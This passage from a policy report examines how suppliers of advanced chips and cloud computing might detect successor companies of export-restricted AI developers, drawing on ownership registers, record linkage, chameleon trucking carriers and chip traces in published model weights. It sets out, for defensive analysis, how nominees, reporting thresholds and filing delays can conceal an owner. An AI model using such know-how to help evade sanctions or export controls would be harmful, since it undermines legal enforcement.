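| Malaysia | Shareholders | 20% | Mainly government agencies |
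| Hong Kong | Shareholders | More than 25% | Law enforcement officers |
| Mainland China | Shareholders of ordinary limited companies | 25% | Government agencies, and banks for their own checks |

The United States briefly had a national register of beneficial owners. Under a law passed in 2021, companies began reporting their owners in January 2024 to FinCEN, the Treasury's financial crimes office. In March 2025, FinCEN's *Beneficial Ownership Information Reporting Requirement Revision and Deadline Extension* (2025) exempted every company formed in the United States. The exemption became permanent in August 2026, according to the Treasury's *FinCEN Permanently Ends Beneficial Ownership Reporting Requirements* (2026). Foreign companies registered to do business in the country must still report their foreign owners, but not their American ones.

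Twenty states and the District of Columbia sued on 27 October 2026 to challenge FinCEN's change to its beneficial ownership reporting rule. They say the change cut the number of companies that must report from more than 32 million to fewer than 30,000, according to Land Line's *BOI reporting*. They also point out that a foreign company can avoid the remaining reporting requirement by doing its American business through an American subsidiary. Sidley's *State Attorneys General Sue to Challenge FinCEN's Beneficial Ownership Reporting Rule* notes that the exemption remains in effect while the case continues.

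Suppliers lost little from the change, because the FinCEN database was never public. A cloud company in Virginia could not have looked up Osier in it. State records often don't help either. Delaware's public record, for example, need not name a company's owners. Government investigators lost more, and they may soon lose the old data too. According to National Law Review's *States Challenge FinCEN's Corporate Transparency Act Exemptions*, FinCEN plans by February 2027 to delete the information that newly exempt companies filed.

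CBS News' *Musk said he'd "look into" a corporate disclosure law* reports that two county prosecutors also sued in November 2026 to stop the deletion, which covers about 15 million records. They argue that the government has to collect the names beforehand because investigators cannot know which companies will matter. This argument is strong in successor cases because a successor's founders may file their papers years before anyone suspects them. Even if a court restored the reporting duty, new filings would show only the current owners.

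The Treasury replies that the cost fell on millions of honest small businesses. FinCEN had estimated the labour cost of the first year's reports at $21.7 billion, or roughly $660 for each company covered. It concluded that reports from domestic companies would not be "highly useful" to law enforcement. The cost is a serious objection to a register of all small businesses, but it would have less force against a register limited to companies that buy or rent advanced chips.

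The United Kingdom publishes the most about company owners. Anyone can search its register for free, including the list of "people with significant control", the British term for beneficial owners. For years nobody checked the entries. *Does Changing the Rules Change Behaviour?* (Findley, Gullo and colleagues, 2022) mentions an entry for a Mr Jesus Christ, resident in "Heaven".

Since 18 November 2025, directors and beneficial owners of UK companies have had to prove who they are. A year later, around 90 per cent of live companies had completed the process, according to Companies House's *Identity verification is making the UK's company register more trustworthy* (2026). ABC Money's *About 90% of live companies complete Companies House identity checks* (2026) reports that the checks led to more than 75,000 corrections of personal data. The first three people convicted of acting as directors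 without verification were fined between £80 and £307, which is too little to deter anyone renting 700 chips.

The identity checks do not yet cover everyone. *Notice served on bogus directors as Companies House changes come into force* reports that the rules will start later for directors that are themselves companies and for the officers of companies listed as controlling owners. People who file documents on a company's behalf will not need verification until November 2027 at the earliest, according to Mondaq's *UK Government Publishes Updated ECCTA Transition Plan*. Even when a listed owner's identity has been verified, that person may not be the company's real owner.

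The European Union opened its company ownership registers to the public and then partly closed them. Under a 2015 directive, members of the public had to show a "legitimate interest" before they could see who owned a company, according to Transparency International EU's *EU legislative framework on beneficial ownership* (2026). A 2018 amendment dropped that condition. In November 2022, the EU's Court of Justice struck down the amendment because public access interfered too much with owners' privacy.

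A new directive restores the earlier condition but makes it easier to meet. It presumes that journalists, campaigners and academics who work on money laundering have a legitimate interest, so they don't have to justify each request separately, according to Transparency International's *Countdown to new EU beneficial ownership rules*. Malta, for instance, introduced a three-tier system of access on 10 July 2026, as Mifsud Advocates explain.

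It is doubtful that a chip supplier would qualify. The test concerns money laundering, terrorist financing and related crimes, which may not include a breach of an American export control. The directive covers businesses that want to keep money laundering out of a transaction, but a supplier checking Osier for links to Marlstone would have to interpret that ground very broadly.

From 10 July 2027 a single EU regulation will also define who counts as an owner, according to Hogan Lovells' *Changes in Beneficial Ownership rules under the new EU Anti-Money Laundering Regulation*. Baker McKenzie's *European Union new UBO rules come into force* (2026) describes separate tests for control and for ownership, which starts at exactly 25 per cent. A company with four equal shareholders will therefore have four reportable owners in Germany, but may have none in the United Kingdom, where a shareholding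 must exceed 25 per cent to count.

In the four Asian jurisdictions, a foreign supplier can usually find a private company's shareholders but not its beneficial owners. Singapore has gone furthest in dealing with nominees. Since June 2025, companies there have had to tell the registrar who each nominee acts for. The public can see only that someone is a nominee, but that gives a supplier good reason to ask who the nominee represents.

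Malaysia, where many of the rented chips are, amended its Companies Act in 2024 to require companies to report beneficial owners holding 20 per cent or more. Mainland China began collecting beneficial ownership information in November 2024. Hong Kong has no central list. Since 2018 each company there has kept its own register of controllers and must show it to law enforcement officers on demand, so an officer cannot consult it without alerting the company.

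### Whether agents ask for identification

The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which sets international standards against money laundering, requires formation agents to identify the real owner of any company they form. Michael Findley, Daniel Nielson and Jason Sharman tested whether agents comply.

*Global Shell Games* (Sharman 2014) describes how researchers posed as 21 invented consultants and emailed agents around the world, asking to buy a shell company (one with no real business of its own). Each email asked what identity documents the agent needed. The researchers counted a reply as compliant if the agent wanted certified photo identification, partly compliant if an ordinary copy would do, and non-compliant if the agent wanted no photo identification.

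In the first round, in 2010 and 2011, the researchers approached almost 3,800 agents a total of 7,146 times. They got 2,781 replies, and in 616 of these (22 per cent) the agent was willing to form a company without photo identification. Agents in the United States rarely answered, but 274 of the 660 who replied asked for no photo identification. That finding matters more now that American companies do not report to FinCEN, because the agent's file may be the only record of a company's owner.

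The researchers also randomly varied the emails to see whether agents were more careful with suspicious customers. The next table uses the figures for agents outside the United States from Zimmerman's *The Truth Behind Anonymous Shell Companies*. The last column is calculated from those figures and leaves out agents who refused or did not answer.

| Customer described in the email | Emails | Offers without photo ID, as a share of all emails | Offers without photo ID, as a share of all offers |
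|---|---|---|---|
| From a rich country with little corruption | 1,118 | 8.7% | 20% |
| Government procurement consultant from a very corrupt country | 429 | 8.9% | 23% |
| Works for an Islamic charity in Saudi Arabia, from a country associated with terrorism | 425 | 5.4% | 17% |
| Offers to pay extra for confidentiality | 381 | 6.0% | 16% |

The terrorism profile reduced the number of anonymous offers, but largely because more agents ignored the email. Agents who did offer a company were only slightly more likely to ask for identification. *Results from the First International Field Experiment on Corporate Transparency* (Findley, Nielson and Sharman, 2014) reports that the profile also reduced the number of fully compliant replies. The agents seem to have had a standard procedure, which they either applied to a customer or did not.

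*Anonymous shell companies* (Allred, Findley and colleagues, 2017) compared 1,639 company-formation agents in 176 countries and found that those in tax havens were the most careful. In tax havens, 36.5 per cent of approaches led to a request for certified identification, against about 13 per cent in rich OECD countries and 9.6 per cent in developing countries. Tax havens had been under pressure from the FATF for years. A supplier may therefore be wrong to trust a customer from Delaware more than one from the Cayman Islands.

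A country's laws also poorly predicted what its agents did. Allred and colleagues found that the FATF's grades for national rules on beneficial ownership explained less than 4 per cent of the variation in agents' compliance.

Findley and colleagues repeated the experiment in 2020 and 2021, after a decade of new laws. Fully compliant replies fell from 9.7 to 5.6 per cent of approaches, and offers without identification rose from 8.7 to 10 per cent. At the later rate, a customer would need to email ten agents, on average, to find a willing one. Emailing thirty would give a 96 per cent chance of finding at least one, if their answers were independent. But the researchers warn that they searched for agents more thoroughly the second time, so the two groups are not strictly comparable. The experiments are better evidence that the new laws brought no large improvement than that compliance got worse.

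For *Banking bad?*, Findley, Nielson and Sharman (2024) approached internationally connected banks on behalf of shell companies they had formed. The banks barely distinguished between high-risk and low-risk customers, if at all. This weakens a micro-deposit check as evidence of who is behind a company, because the check relies on the bank having identified its customer.

The researchers in these experiments usually stopped before buying anything, so they may have missed requests for documents that come later. Sharman had tested this in an earlier study by pursuing 45 agents to the final step, and none changed its requirements. The researchers also found most of their agents by searching the internet. Agents who avoid publicity may be less careful, in which case the results understate the problem.

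A more serious limitation for successor cases is that the researchers tested only whether agents ask for identification, which a nominee can supply. An agent who accepts a certified copy of the nominee's passport meets the study's highest standard. The 10 per cent figure therefore measures how easily someone can buy a company without showing any identification, and buying one with a nominee's identification is probably easier.

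### Where the owner's name disappears

An invented chain shows what a supplier would find. Ms Arden is Marlstone's chief executive. She holds part of Osier Data, which in this version is a British company, through two others:

- Tarn, a Delaware company, owns 24 per cent of Osier.
- Quill, a Singapore company, owns all of Tarn.
- Mr Poole, a nominee, holds all of Quill's shares on Ms Arden's behalf.

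The supplier starts with the British register, which does not list Ms Arden as a beneficial owner of Osier because her stake is below the reporting threshold. Osier's filings show Tarn as a shareholder, so the supplier looks up Tarn in Delaware, where the public record names no owners. The search stops there unless Osier mentions Quill.

If the supplier searches Singapore's company register, it finds Mr Poole, marked as a nominee. If Quill has obeyed the law, the registrar also has Ms Arden's name but will not give it to a private company.

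Ms Arden then buys another 30 per cent of Osier through Tarn, which takes her to 54 per cent. Osier now has to report her to the British register within about two weeks. The public list of shareholders can take much longer to show the purchase, because British companies update it only once a year. If BIS had listed Ms Arden and restored its 50 per cent rule, a supplier that shipped servers to Osier during those two weeks would break the rule with no way to learn of the purchase from the register.

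| Where the supplier looks | What it finds | What hides Ms Arden | Has anyone broken the law? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Osier, while she holds 24% | Tarn, as a shareholder | The reporting threshold | No |
| Tarn | No owners | The state does not publish them | No |
| Quill | Mr Poole, a declared nominee | Closed access | No |
| Osier, days after she reaches 54% | Tarn, still at 24% | The filing delay | No |
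| Osier, if it later reports Mr Poole as its owner | Mr Poole, with a verified identity | A false filing | Yes |

Only the last row requires a lie. In the others, everyone has followed the rules and the supplier still cannot find Ms Arden.

The supplier can learn more by asking Osier for the whole ownership chain, with documents for each link, and then checking the answer against the registers. Quill's own register of controllers should name Ms Arden, and Osier could ask Quill for a copy. If either company refuses, the supplier can decline the business.

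### Should the registers be open?

Supporters of open registers regard publication as part of a bargain. *Why identity verification is good for business* (2025), by the British registrar Companies House, explains that companies accept it in return for limited liability. People who deal with a company cannot normally pursue its owners for its debts, so it seems fair that they should at least know who the owners are. Companies House puts the value of its data to users at between £1 billion and £3 billion a year.

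There is also good evidence that hidden ownership does harm. Sharman cites a 2011 review of 213 large corruption cases, 150 of which involved shell companies or, more rarely, trusts. Open registers also let outsiders find links that officials have missed. Journalists traced many of the known links between Chinese server makers, partly from company records, and some did so before BIS acted.

The argument against public registers is that they expose people who have done nothing wrong. In the case that led to the 2022 ruling, a company owner argued that public access would put him and his family at risk of kidnapping and extortion. Anyone can copy a public register, so owners who later show that they are in danger cannot get their information back. The court did not object to narrower access, and in a later Italian case it held that access limited to people with a legitimate interest is compatible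 with the right to privacy, according to eucrim's *Italian Trust Mandates May Be Subject to Beneficial Ownership Transparency Rules*.

Privacy is a convincing reason to withhold home addresses and full dates of birth, which a supplier does not need, but a weaker reason to withhold the name of someone who controls a company seeking a thousand advanced chips. Governments that will not open their registers to everyone could still let suppliers of chips and large-scale computing search them, and log each search to discourage misuse. In the invented chain, the supplier would then learn Ms Arden's name as soon as it reached Quill. Journalists should keep their access too, since they have less reason than a seller to accept an answer that lets the sale go ahead.

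### A perfect register

It is unclear how many successors would be exposed even if every country had an accurate, open register of company owners, updated daily and with no minimum stake. Some campaigners and officials nevertheless write as if complete registers would end the use of companies as disguises.

A perfect register would identify renamed companies, because a company normally keeps its registration number and the register lists its former names. Existing registers already do this well. For example, Megaspeed's history under its earlier name was publicly available. A perfect register would also reveal every subsidiary and every hidden shareholding, including Ms Arden's.

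If company registers reliably identified every real owner, a developer that wanted to control another company secretly could not own any of it. It would have to rely on the loyalty of the real owners, who could keep the profits, sell the company or stop taking instructions.

A front company could have an accurate register entry. If a Malaysian businessman owns a trading firm and agrees to buy servers for Marlstone, the register will correctly name him as the owner. But registers do not record where the servers go, which is what matters for enforcing sanctions.

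A spin-off with new owners would also show no link to the sanctioned company in a register. A perfect register would have shown whether Sugon held any shares in Nettrix. If Sugon's denial was true, the register would have confirmed it, and suppliers might have taken this as proof that the two companies were unconnected. Nettrix would then have looked safer, even though its staff and products were the same.

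British directors and owners now receive a personal code when they verify their identity, which lets Companies House link all the posts a person holds, according to Herrington Carmichael's *Identity Verification at Companies House*. If a director of Marlstone's British subsidiary later became a director of Osier, the registrar could see the connection. A system like this would miss most of the roughly 200 people who reportedly left Sugon for Nettrix, because company registers do not list engineers and few of those who left are likely to have been directors.

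## Linking a new customer to a restricted developer

A supplier may hold information that connects Osier Data's engineers to Marlstone, even though a company register will not. It can compare Osier's name, address, directors, telephone numbers, bank account and internet addresses with the records of Marlstone's closed account, and look up where Osier's staff used to work. Some details will match by coincidence, and a careful successor will have changed many of the others. Record linkage is the statistical term for deciding whether two such records belong together.

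### What each match is worth

A match is stronger evidence if it would rarely happen by chance. Hundreds of unrelated companies may share a formation agent's address, but two companies with the same mobile number almost certainly have some connection. In 1969 Ivan Fellegi and Alan Sunter, statisticians at Canada's national statistical office, turned this idea into a formula. For each detail, the supplier estimates two probabilities:

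- *m* is the probability that the detail matches a restricted developer's records if the customer is that developer's successor.
- *u* is the probability that it matches some restricted developer's records anyway, if the customer is unrelated to any of them.

A match adds log₂(*m* / *u*) points to the customer's score. A mismatch adds log₂((1 − *m*) / (1 − *u*)), which is normally negative. Each extra point doubles the odds that the customer is a successor.

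The probabilities in this table are invented.

| Detail | *m* | *u* | Points for a match | Points for a mismatch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company name | 0.05 | 0.0001 | +8.97 | −0.07 |
| Address | 0.3 | 0.001 | +8.23 | −0.51 |
| Telephone number | 0.2 | 0.00001 | +14.29 | −0.32 |
| Several engineers' previous employer | 0.7 | 0.002 | +8.45 | −1.73 |

Suppose several of Osier's engineers came from Marlstone, but Osier's name, address and telephone number are new. Its score is 8.45 − 0.07 − 0.51 − 0.32 = 7.55, which multiplies the odds that it is a successor by about 187. If 50 in every 100,000 new customers are successors, the odds start at 1 to 1,999, and the evidence raises them to about 1 to 11. Osier therefore has only a 9 per cent chance of being a successor. If it had also kept Marlstone's address, its score would be 16.29 and the chance about 98 per cent.

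A difference in name is almost no evidence against a link between a new customer and a restricted developer, because nearly every successor changes its name. In most other uses of record linkage, such as matching a patient's hospital records, it would be strong evidence against a link.

Fellegi and Sunter proposed two thresholds. The supplier treats scores above the upper one as links and scores below the lower one as non-links, and a person examines the cases in between. With the figures above, a customer that scores above about 11 points is more likely than not to be a successor.

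A supplier can measure *u* from its ordinary customers, but *m* is difficult to estimate because there are far too few well-documented successors, such as Nettrix, to show how often a successor keeps its old address. Adding the points also assumes that the details are independent, meaning that a chance match on one doesn't make a chance match on another more likely.

### Why most flagged customers may be innocent

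Even an accurate test can flag mostly innocent companies if successors are rare. Suppose a supplier takes on 100,000 new customers, 50 of them successors. Its test catches 90 per cent of successors and wrongly flags 1 per cent of everyone else. It will flag 45 successors and about 1,000 innocent customers, so only about one flag in 23 is correct.

The supplier can then apply a second test to the customers it has flagged. This test catches 80 per cent of successors and wrongly flags 1 per cent of innocent customers. If the two tests are independent, 36 successors and about 10 innocent customers will fail both.

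| Customers flagged | Successors | Innocent customers | Correct flags |
|---|---|---|---|
| By the first test | 45 | About 1,000 | 4% |
| By both tests, if independent | 36 | About 10 | 78% |
| By both, if the second repeats 30% of the first's false alarms | 36 | About 300 | 11% |
| By both, if the second repeats all of them | 36 | About 1,000 | 3% |

The last two rows are more realistic than they may look. If the first test compares addresses and the second compares directors, an honest company that bought both services from a large formation agent may well fail both tests. The second test then seems to confirm the first but adds little evidence. A better second test would go wrong for different reasons than the first. Comparing engineers' work histories would probably do so.

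Dependence between the tests affects the number of false alarms much more than the number of successors caught. Depending on how the tests are related, between 35 and 40 of the 50 successors will fail both, while the number of innocent customers who fail both could be anywhere from zero to about 1,000.

Requiring two failures also means that the supplier misses 14 successors instead of 5. Whether that is worthwhile depends on what happens to a flagged customer. If staff spend two hours on each of the 1,045 customers flagged by the first test, they need about 2,090 hours, a little more than one employee's year. A large cloud company could staff that, so the first test is good enough for deciding whom to question, though nowhere near good enough for deciding whom to refuse.

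### Chameleon trucking firms

The best measurements of this problem come from American road transport. If the Federal Motor Carrier Safety Administration (FMCSA) orders an unsafe trucking or bus company off the road, the owner can register a new company, which officials call a chameleon carrier. In August 2008, a bus crash in Sherman, Texas, killed 17 people. Investigators concluded that the operator was a chameleon carrier and that FMCSA had shut down its predecessor two months before the crash.

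The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, tried to find such companies in *Motor Carrier Safety* (2012). It compared new applicants with every company that had registered since 1974 and gave points for each matching detail, generally more for rarer matches.

| Detail | Pairs of companies that matched | Points |
|---|---|---|
| Address | 10,032,429 | 0.5 |
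| Company name | 3,073,264 | 1, but only if an officer's name matches too |
| Officer's name | 251,337 | 1, but only if the company name matches too |
| Dun & Bradstreet business number | 909 | 2 |
| Employer tax number | 231 | 2 |
| Social security number | 201 | 2 |

A matching telephone number earned 1 point. GAO chose the points after talking to officials and looking at how common each match was, so they only loosely follow the Fellegi–Sunter formula. Address matches were about 50,000 times as common as Social Security number matches, but a Social Security number match earned only four times as many points as an address match. If successors kept their address and Social Security number equally often, the two matches would be more than 15 points apart under the formula.

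GAO flagged an applicant only if the older company also had a motive to disappear, such as a fine, a severe crash or a bankruptcy. One applicant matched an older company on six details but was not flagged because the older company had no such history. An AI supplier can apply the same condition by comparing customers only with restricted developers.

GAO set the threshold at 1.5 points, the score at which companies with a motive were most over-represented among the matches. At that score, these companies were 2.6 times as likely as others to match a new applicant in 2009, and 2.2 times as likely in 2010.

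A shared address and telephone number add up to exactly 1.5, which meets a threshold of "1.5 or greater" but not one that requires a score above 1.5. GAO wrote that a score had to exceed 1.5. FMCSA's *The Implementation of a Risk-Based Vetting Methodology to Identify Chameleon Carriers* (2013) uses both wordings.

GAO flagged 5,640 (1.7 per cent) of about 326,000 applicants between 2005 and 2010. Of the flagged applicants, 18 per cent later had a severe crash, compared with 6 per cent of the others. The flag helped to predict severe crashes, but GAO did not investigate the flagged companies to see how many were chameleons.

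Its figures allow a rough estimate of the number of likely chameleons. In 2010, 1,331 older companies with a motive matched a new applicant. If they had matched at the same rate as companies without a motive, there would have been about 616 matches. The other 715, or 54 per cent, are likely chameleons. Even this may be too high, because an owner whose business has gone bankrupt can lawfully start another.

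FMCSA was already vetting every new bus company and household mover by hand. Between August 2008 and May 2011, six specialists handled 5,777 applications. They approved 3,248 and rejected 1,408, in some cases because the applicant did not answer a question. Another 594 applicants withdrew. The remaining 527 were movers who switched to applying as freight carriers, which FMCSA did not vet. FMCSA suspected that some of them switched to avoid the checks. A restricted developer could similarly move from a cloud company that vets new customers to one that does not.

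### What followed the 2012 study

FMCSA built GAO's formula into a screening tool called ARCHI and loaded it with 3,742 recent applications. The agency judged the tool "generally" successful but gave no error rates, which it planned to measure by September 2014. It also found that new applicants often had no Dun & Bradstreet number, so the tool often lacked one of its strongest signals for them. According to GAO, FMCSA screened all new applicants from February 2016.

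Chameleon carriers are still common. FreightWaves' *Inside hotshot trucking's ghost fleets* describes 32 companies that had registered 38 trucks between them, though inspectors had recorded 6,082 different vehicles under their names. Inspectors had stopped one Ford pickup 15 times under seven companies' registrations. Many of the companies were only a year or two old.

The vehicles revealed links that did not appear on the registration forms. GAO had considered matching vehicle numbers but left them out of its formula. A match can have an ordinary explanation, since companies buy used trucks from one another. A supplier of rented computing power has less evidence of this kind, because the chips belong to the data centre and stay there when the tenant changes its name.

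In May 2026 FMCSA launched a registration system, Motus, which requires identity documents, face scans and checks on the business (MeriTalk's *DOT Unveils 'Motus' Truck Registration System*). Benesch's *FMCSA MOTUS Implementation* (2026) reports that some legitimate carriers had trouble linking their old accounts, which left customers unsure whether those carriers were still authorised to operate. FleetOwner's *REVOKE Act targets chameleon carriers through tighter DOT registration rules* (2026) describes a bill that would let the transportation secretary inactivate certain registrations immediately. This would stop chameleon carriers sooner but do more harm to a carrier flagged by mistake.

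FMCSA also has to prove its suspicions. GAO describes a federal test that uses eight factors to decide whether one company is the successor of another. Seven are whether the new company has the same employees, supervisors, premises, products, name, assets or general operations, and the eighth is whether it presents itself to the public as a continuation of the old one. Officials weigh the factors equally and do not require all eight. Some evidence is very direct. In an earlier investigation, GAO found a banned company's business cards on the counter of a new coach company in California.

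State laws can be much narrower. Florida's law requires the same officers, directors and shareholders, so an owner might avoid it by naming a spouse as the new company's officer. In 2012 FMCSA adopted a single national standard so that it no longer had to apply the law of each carrier's home state.

BIS has no such test for the Entity List. A test for AI developers could consider engineers, code and customers instead of premises and products. This would suit a case like Nettrix better than a test based on share ownership.

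### Phoenix companies

A phoenix company continues a failed company's business but leaves its debts behind. Investigators often look for phoenixes by mapping what companies share. *GOTCHA! Network-Based Fraud Detection for Social Security Fraud* applies this approach to companies that deliberately go bankrupt to avoid paying social security contributions.

The method builds a network that connects companies to the resources they have used and weights the links by time. It then spreads suspicion from companies already known to be fraudulent to their resources, and from those resources to other companies that use them. DBTA's *Fraud Analytics Using Social Networks* explains that a bankrupt company's resources may move to several old and new companies, forming a web that the authorities can trace. *Guilt-by-Constellation*, by Van Vlasselaer, Akoglu and colleagues, examines groups of connected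 companies, since a group can be suspicious even if no single link is.

Mapping staff moves between companies could help detect a developer that divided its staff among several successors. If four companies each hired 50 of its engineers and used a different supplier, each supplier might see ordinary recruitment, but a map of all four companies would show 200 people leaving one employer. An AI supplier would find this method harder to use than a social security agency would, because the agency has a list of past frauds to learn from and the companies it investigates must deal with it, while the supplier has few confirmed successors to study and its customers can go elsewhere.

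*Uncovering the Size of the Illegal Corporate Service Provider Industry*, a Dutch study from 2021, estimated how many people were providing company directors and addresses without a licence by investigating only a sample. The researchers compared 36,543 directors with 909 licensed providers and picked out the directors who closely resembled at least three of the providers. They then checked 100 of these directors by hand and estimated that there were between 161 and 572 unlicensed providers. The range is wide, but GAO's study produced no comparable estimate. A cloud company could similarly check a random sample of its flagged customers to estimate how often it flags customers wrongly.

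Formation agents are a problem for any network method, because they link hundreds of companies that have nothing else in common. *Identifying tax evasion in Mexico with tools from network science* (2021) warns that honest companies can have the same statistical patterns as evaders. It adds that software trained on known cases will miss new forms of evasion, and that evaders will change their behaviour once they know what the software detects. It recommends using such methods to decide whom to investigate first and leaving the final decision to people.

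### The size and pattern of a training run

A cloud company's technical data can contain signs that a customer is training a large model, but many lawful customers do that too. Suppose half of all successors want between 500 and 757 chips, compared with 5 per cent of other customers. A request in that range would then raise the odds that a customer is a successor tenfold, but only from about 1 in 2,000 to 1 in 200.

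The supplier might learn more from Osier's pattern of work if it had once hosted Marlstone and could compare the two. Osier might start its jobs in the same order, save its progress at the same intervals or choose the same unusual settings. But developers share a lot of training software, so the supplier would need to find habits that other customers lack.

Computers also leave small numerical traces in a model's output. *How a bug of AI hardware may become a feature* describes tests of AI models on dozens of combinations of hardware and software. Repeated runs on the same combination nearly always gave identical results, while different combinations produced small, consistent differences. These traces could help an inspector test a claim about which chips a data centre was using. They would not identify the customer, because any two customers with the same hardware and software would leave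 the same trace.

### Chip traces in published models

In November 2026 Will DePue, a former OpenAI researcher who leads Unemployment Labs, reported finding traces of Nvidia's Blackwell chips in six Chinese AI models. These recent chips need an American licence for export to China. The models came from DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, MiniMax and Ant Group, which had published the weights.

Kasanmascheff, in *DeepSeek AI Model Files Point to Training on Nvidia Blackwell Chips*, explains how the arrangement of a model's starting values can reveal which type of chip produced them. Software fills the model with these random-looking values before training begins. A number called the seed determines their sequence, and the chip divides the work of placing them among parallel workers. With 48 workers, the first fills positions 1, 49 and 97, while with 40 it fills positions 1, 41 and 81. The number of workers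 depends on the type of chip, so the arrangement can too.

Training changes most of the starting values but leaves a few unchanged, such as those for symbols that never appear in the training data. DePue searched about six trillion combinations of seed and arrangement for ones that reproduced these unchanged values.

The strongest result came from running the software on real chips. A Blackwell B300 exactly reproduced 445 of the 469 rows of values that DePue selected from DeepSeek-V4-Flash. An older H100 reproduced the surviving values in DeepSeek-V3, an earlier model. Neither chip could reproduce the other model's values, and the values no longer matched when the seed was changed by one.

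The method also gave the right answer for 24 models whose developers had disclosed their hardware, according to Financial Express' *Nvidia’s export-restricted chips, China’s AI rise*. That result is good but not conclusive by itself, since a method that was wrong 10 per cent of the time would get all 24 right about once in 12 attempts. The exact match on physical chips is much better evidence.

The one known alternative explanation is an AMD chip with some of its processing units switched off, which can produce the same arrangement. DePue ruled this out for DeepSeek-V4-Flash by examining the values themselves and considers it very unlikely for the other five models.

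The Vanguard's *Study Links Six Chinese AI Models to Nvidia Blackwell Chips* found no response from any developer in the reports it reviewed. Soha's *Phát hiện dấu vết chip NVIDIA Blackwell trong sáu mô hình AI* summarises the closest thing to a rebuttal, an analysis by New Runtime. New Runtime objected that the public code came with data for only five sets of weights, leaving out two of the six models, and that no outside group had fully repeated the tests on physical chips. DePue says that senior researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic checked the results, but has not named the researchers. New Runtime's objections are reasons to repeat the tests but do not identify a mistake in them.

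DePue's report says the traces "do not establish where the chips were located, how access was obtained", or whether anyone broke export controls. A developer could also create the starting values on one chip and train the model on another. The report is a better guide than DePue's less careful claim on social media of "conclusive forensic evidence" that the developers had built their newest models on Blackwell chips (Blaze Media's *Nvidia scandal gets crazier* (2026)).

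The developers may have rented the chips. Tom's Hardware's *Researchers allege DeepSeek, Kimi, and other Chinese AI models were trained* described renting Blackwell chips abroad as legal for Chinese companies, though BIS now maintains that some such arrangements already needed a licence. According to The Decoder's *Google, OpenAI, and Anthropic are all bracing for Deepseek's next big release*, a US official quoted by Reuters said that DeepSeek's chips were probably in Inner Mongolia. The traces cannot show where the chips were. The official also expected DeepSeek to remove technical signs of American chips before releasing its model. If DeepSeek tried, it missed these traces, but developers who have read DePue's report can remove such traces more thoroughly from future releases.

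### From a chip to a developer

A supplier cannot identify a chip's user just by identifying the chip. If Osier published a model with Blackwell traces, a supplier would learn that Osier had probably used Blackwell chips, as many lawful companies do. The arrangement of the values would not connect Osier to Marlstone.

A shared random seed might link a new customer to a restricted developer. DePue recovered the same seed from DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-V4-Flash, which suggests that DeepSeek reused its settings. If Marlstone and Osier had both used the same nine-digit seed, it would probably not be a coincidence. But programmers often choose memorable seeds such as 42, and a match on one of those would be very weak evidence. The Fellegi–Sunter formula gives such a match little weight because a popular seed has a high *u*, the probability that unrelated developers would share it.

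Other methods test whether one model descends from another. *SeedPrints* uses small biases that come from a model's random starting values and persist through training. These biases could show that Osier had continued training one of Marlstone's models.

However, anyone may build on a model whose weights are public. Cisco's *Models Don't Have Passports* (2026) notes that some of Nvidia's models use weights from Alibaba's Qwen, but this does not make Nvidia Alibaba's successor. Shared ancestry is much stronger evidence if Marlstone never released the original model, because Osier must then have got the weights from someone with access to them. Even then, Osier could have bought or stolen them without being Marlstone's successor.

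All this evidence comes late, because a supplier can examine the weights only after Osier has used the computing power to train a model and has published that model. The evidence could still help the supplier decide whether to renew the contract.

### Sharing refusals between suppliers

Suppliers could catch more successors by pooling their records. If Osier pays for its new customer account from Marlstone's old bank account, only the company that used to serve Marlstone would notice. Anthropic says it shares intelligence about misuse with authorities and industry partners where appropriate, but sharing a list of refused customers would go further.

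One mistake could exclude an honest company from the whole market. Suppose one cloud company wrongly refuses Osier and tells nine others, which also refuse it. The first company may then take the nine refusals as confirmation, although all ten are based on the same error. Suppliers should therefore share their evidence and its source, such as "this bank account paid for an account we closed in March", and each should decide for itself.

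Privacy law also limits what suppliers can share. The European Union's data protection regulation protects people, not companies, but a file on Osier would contain the names of its directors, engineers and account holders. A supplier subject to the regulation needs a lawful reason to pass these names on, should share no more than necessary and must usually tell the people concerned. Preventing fraud can be a lawful reason, but a person's past job at Marlstone, with no sign of wrongdoing, would be a much weaker one.

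Suppliers can reduce the exposure by comparing scrambled versions of account and telephone numbers, so each learns only which numbers match. Simple scrambling gives little protection, because someone could scramble every possible telephone number and compare the results with the list. Stronger cryptographic methods prevent this but are harder to run.

Competition law raises a separate problem because these suppliers are rivals. In *Cement Manufacturers Protective Association v. United States* (1925), the US Supreme Court allowed cement makers to share information that helped them stop contractors from obtaining cement by fraud. An agreement among suppliers not to serve Osier would be riskier because it could be an illegal boycott. This is another reason to share evidence and leave the decision to each supplier.

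Section 314(b) of the USA PATRIOT Act gives American banks some legal protection when they tell one another about suspected money laundering. Congress could give cloud and AI companies similar protection, provided they correct errors and do not use the information commercially.

### How a wrongly flagged company can appeal

An unlisted company that a supplier has refused may have nowhere to appeal, because BIS's procedure for removal from the Entity List is only for listed parties. Its only options may be the supplier's own review process, if there is one, or another supplier.

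The procedure at FMCSA, the trucking regulator, is a better model. When its screening finds a suspicious match, FMCSA asks the applicant to explain it before deciding. GAO mentions divorce, a death, relocation and new business opportunities as possible good explanations. FMCSA must support a rejection with findings of fact, so it cannot reject an applicant on a computer's score alone.

FMCSA also assigns the burden of proof differently for new and existing carriers. An applicant for operating authority has to satisfy the agency, but once a carrier has that authority, the agency has to prove that the carrier is a chameleon, which can take months or even years. Cloud suppliers could reasonably do the same, asking a new customer to explain a match but requiring stronger evidence before cutting off an existing one, whose business may depend on the service.

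A customer needs to know roughly why it was flagged to make a useful appeal. A supplier could tell Osier that the concern is its engineers' previous employer without revealing which names matched or how it scored them. Osier could then show who owns it, who its customers are and what it is building. Someone who did not make the original decision should review the response by a fixed date. If the supplier was wrong, it should send a correction to everyone it shared the flag with.

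Waiting for a review can ruin a small company. A cloud company could let Osier rent 20 chips while it reviews the case. That would keep an honest start-up working but be of little use to a developer that needs hundreds.

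## Whether restrictions hold when companies can be replaced

Every method of identifying successors misses some of them, and a developer needs only one undetected company to start buying again. A sceptic might therefore argue as follows:

1. A restricted developer can create a successor cheaply.
2. Governments take much longer to list a company than its founders took to register it.
3. Suppliers cannot see who finally uses their chips, computing power or models.
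4. Therefore restrictions change the names on the contracts but not what the developers obtain.

The first three statements are all at least partly true. Nettrix, for instance, stayed unlisted for more than five years. But the conclusion follows only if the new company can obtain as much as the old one, as quickly and at about the same price. That is roughly true for API accounts but much more doubtful for a thousand advanced chips.

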